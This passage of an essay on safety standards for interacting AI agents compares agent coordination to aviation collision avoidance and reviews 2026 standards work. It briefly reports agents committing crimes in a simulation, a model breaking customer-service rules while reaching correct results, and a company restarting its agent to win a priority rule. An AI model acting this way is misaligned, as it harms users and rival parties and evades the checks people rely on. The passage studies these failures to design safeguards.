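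Punishing agents afterwards worked less well. In another study, the median time between a punishment and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. One agent, whose instructions encouraged crime, committed at least 86% of the crimes, so the result may not apply to other agents.

These results support blocking forbidden actions in advance and letting each side verify the checks. But Hyland-Wood and Robinson's team tested its own system, used only one model, and gave the agents no way to attack the system itself.

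### Testing pairs or testing against a standard

Ten agents make 55 pairings to test, counting each agent paired with itself. If every developer released a new version each month, there would be 120 releases a year, each with ten pairings to test, or 1,200 pairings in total. With a shared standard, developers would need ten conformance tests at first, to check whether each agent follows the standard, and one more for each new release.

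But the standard itself has to be sound. If it contained the first set of calendar rules, all ten agents could pass their conformance tests, and any pair could still sell the same room twice after a lost message. Someone therefore has to prove that the rules are compatible and safe, and state the assumptions clearly. The tests should also include lost messages, wrong clocks and partners that break the rules.

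Tests that look only at the final result can miss violations. Xiao and colleagues checked recorded customer-service conversations by Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025. Depending on the type of task, the model reached the right result in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, but it broke at least one rule on every one of those tasks. One common violation, messaging the customer in the same turn as a tool call, was minor, but a test of the final result alone would also have missed more serious ones.

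Testing can also put a limit on how often failures occur. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, this chance must be no more than 5% when *p* is 1 in 100,000:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.00001) ≈ 300,000

So a developer would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurred, the total would rise to about 474,000. Testing all 55 pairings separately would take 16.5 million trials without a failure. A new version of an agent would require new trials for every pairing that includes it.

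The trials must also be independent and resemble real encounters. Running one scenario 300,000 times shows little about other scenarios, and a test gives the wrong failure rate if its mix of scenarios doesn't match real encounters. Bak and Tran searched for collisions in the ACAS Xu networks and found failures that 1.5 million random encounters would usually have missed.

Whether a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 encounters is good enough depends on how often the agents meet. In EUROCONTROL's year of European radar data, both aircraft received an advisory in 170 encounters. At that frequency, a failure would happen about once in 600 years. A booking platform that handled a million encounters a day would have ten failures every day.

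### What carries over from aviation

Aviation has several advantages that agent developers would have to replace:

| | Aircraft | Language-model agents | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Few actions** | Climb, descend or turn, at a few set rates | Any series of tool calls, plus free text | A short list of permitted operations on shared resources |
| **Known physics** | The airframe limits acceleration | A script can make thousands of changes in seconds | Access permissions and limits on the number of changes |
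| **One standard** | All TCAS II units use one published logic | Each developer trains its own models | A shared protocol that monitors enforce |
| **Fixed identities** | Each aircraft has a transponder address | A developer can copy or restart an agent at any time | An identity tied to the company |

An agent's permissions are the closest equivalent to an aircraft's physical limits. A worst-case proof for a calendar could assume that an agent might do anything its permissions allow, much as the proofs for aircraft assume that an aircraft might do anything its airframe allows. That would make a proof possible without analysing the model, but only if the permissions are narrow and the agent can't get around them.

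If the priority rule lets the agent with the lower random number go first, it matters whether the number is tied to the agent or to its company. A company that restarts its agent 1,000 times and keeps the lowest number will go first 99.9% of the time against a rival that draws once. Tying the number to the company would prevent this, but it could give the same company priority every time. A coin toss that both sides can check would be fairer.

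NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a paper from a US government cybersecurity centre, asks whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task. At least part of the identity should be fixed if it is used to settle priority between agents.

Some features of TCAS, such as messages that rule out one action and manoeuvres that don't rely on the other aircraft, would suit software agents with little change. For example, an agent could check the calendar again just before making a change, even if it already has the other agent's promise.

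### Agent standards in 2026

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme for agent standards. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes plans to support industry-led standards and open-source protocols, and to research agent security and identity. According to *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST's guidelines will be voluntary and its research will cover interactions between agents. This work could help agents identify each other and exchange messages, but it doesn't include a rule for which agent should give way.

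Progress has been slow. NIST asked for comments on agent security by March and on agent identity by April. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents create new security threats. Commenters said one role for government was to promote standards. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a NIST series on agent identity in October.

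In mid-November, however, NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) was still seeking feedback on what its identity project should cover. Its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* says the feedback will inform a draft project description ("SI" stands for super intelligence). The leadership of the wider programme may also change. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials will move there from the NIST centre that launched the programme.

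Work outside NIST is also at an early stage. MPAC is a draft from a research team. In their report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards and methods for evaluating groups of agents among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill. They also warn of failures between organisations' agents that no single organisation's controls can address.

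### Is it too early for standards?

There is a good case for waiting to set a standard. Researchers have run few tests in which agents from different developers have conflicting goals, so it isn't clear which failures a standard most needs to prevent. In GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up*, Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's AI standards work, says the standards community has "barely got our hands around" how to measure and evaluate even older kinds of AI.

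A bad standard could also take as long to replace as TCAS II's faulty reversal logic did. Agents change much faster than aircraft, so a detailed standard written now could soon restrict better designs.

But developers will choose conventions even if nobody writes a standard. One company may treat silence as permission while another treats it as refusal, and changing either convention could become difficult once many customers depend on it. Ciliberto and colleagues argue for building enforceable commitments into agent protocols now, while the protocols are still being developed. In aviation, DO-382, the standard for how different collision avoidance systems should interact, came 30 years after TCAS II entered service. That delay was manageable because airliners all used the same logic, but AI agents don't.

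The arguments for waiting are strongest for rules about fairness or negotiation, where developers disagree about what a good result is. They are weaker for basic rules, such as how an agent identifies its company, how it claims a resource, when the claim ends and what silence means. Developers can prove useful properties of these basic rules without knowing how future models will work.

Agents could also allow for later changes in protocol by first listing the coordination methods they support, as ACAS Xa's designers planned for aircraft. Two new agents could then use a better protocol with each other and the older one with all other agents. They would also need a safe default for partners that share none of their methods.
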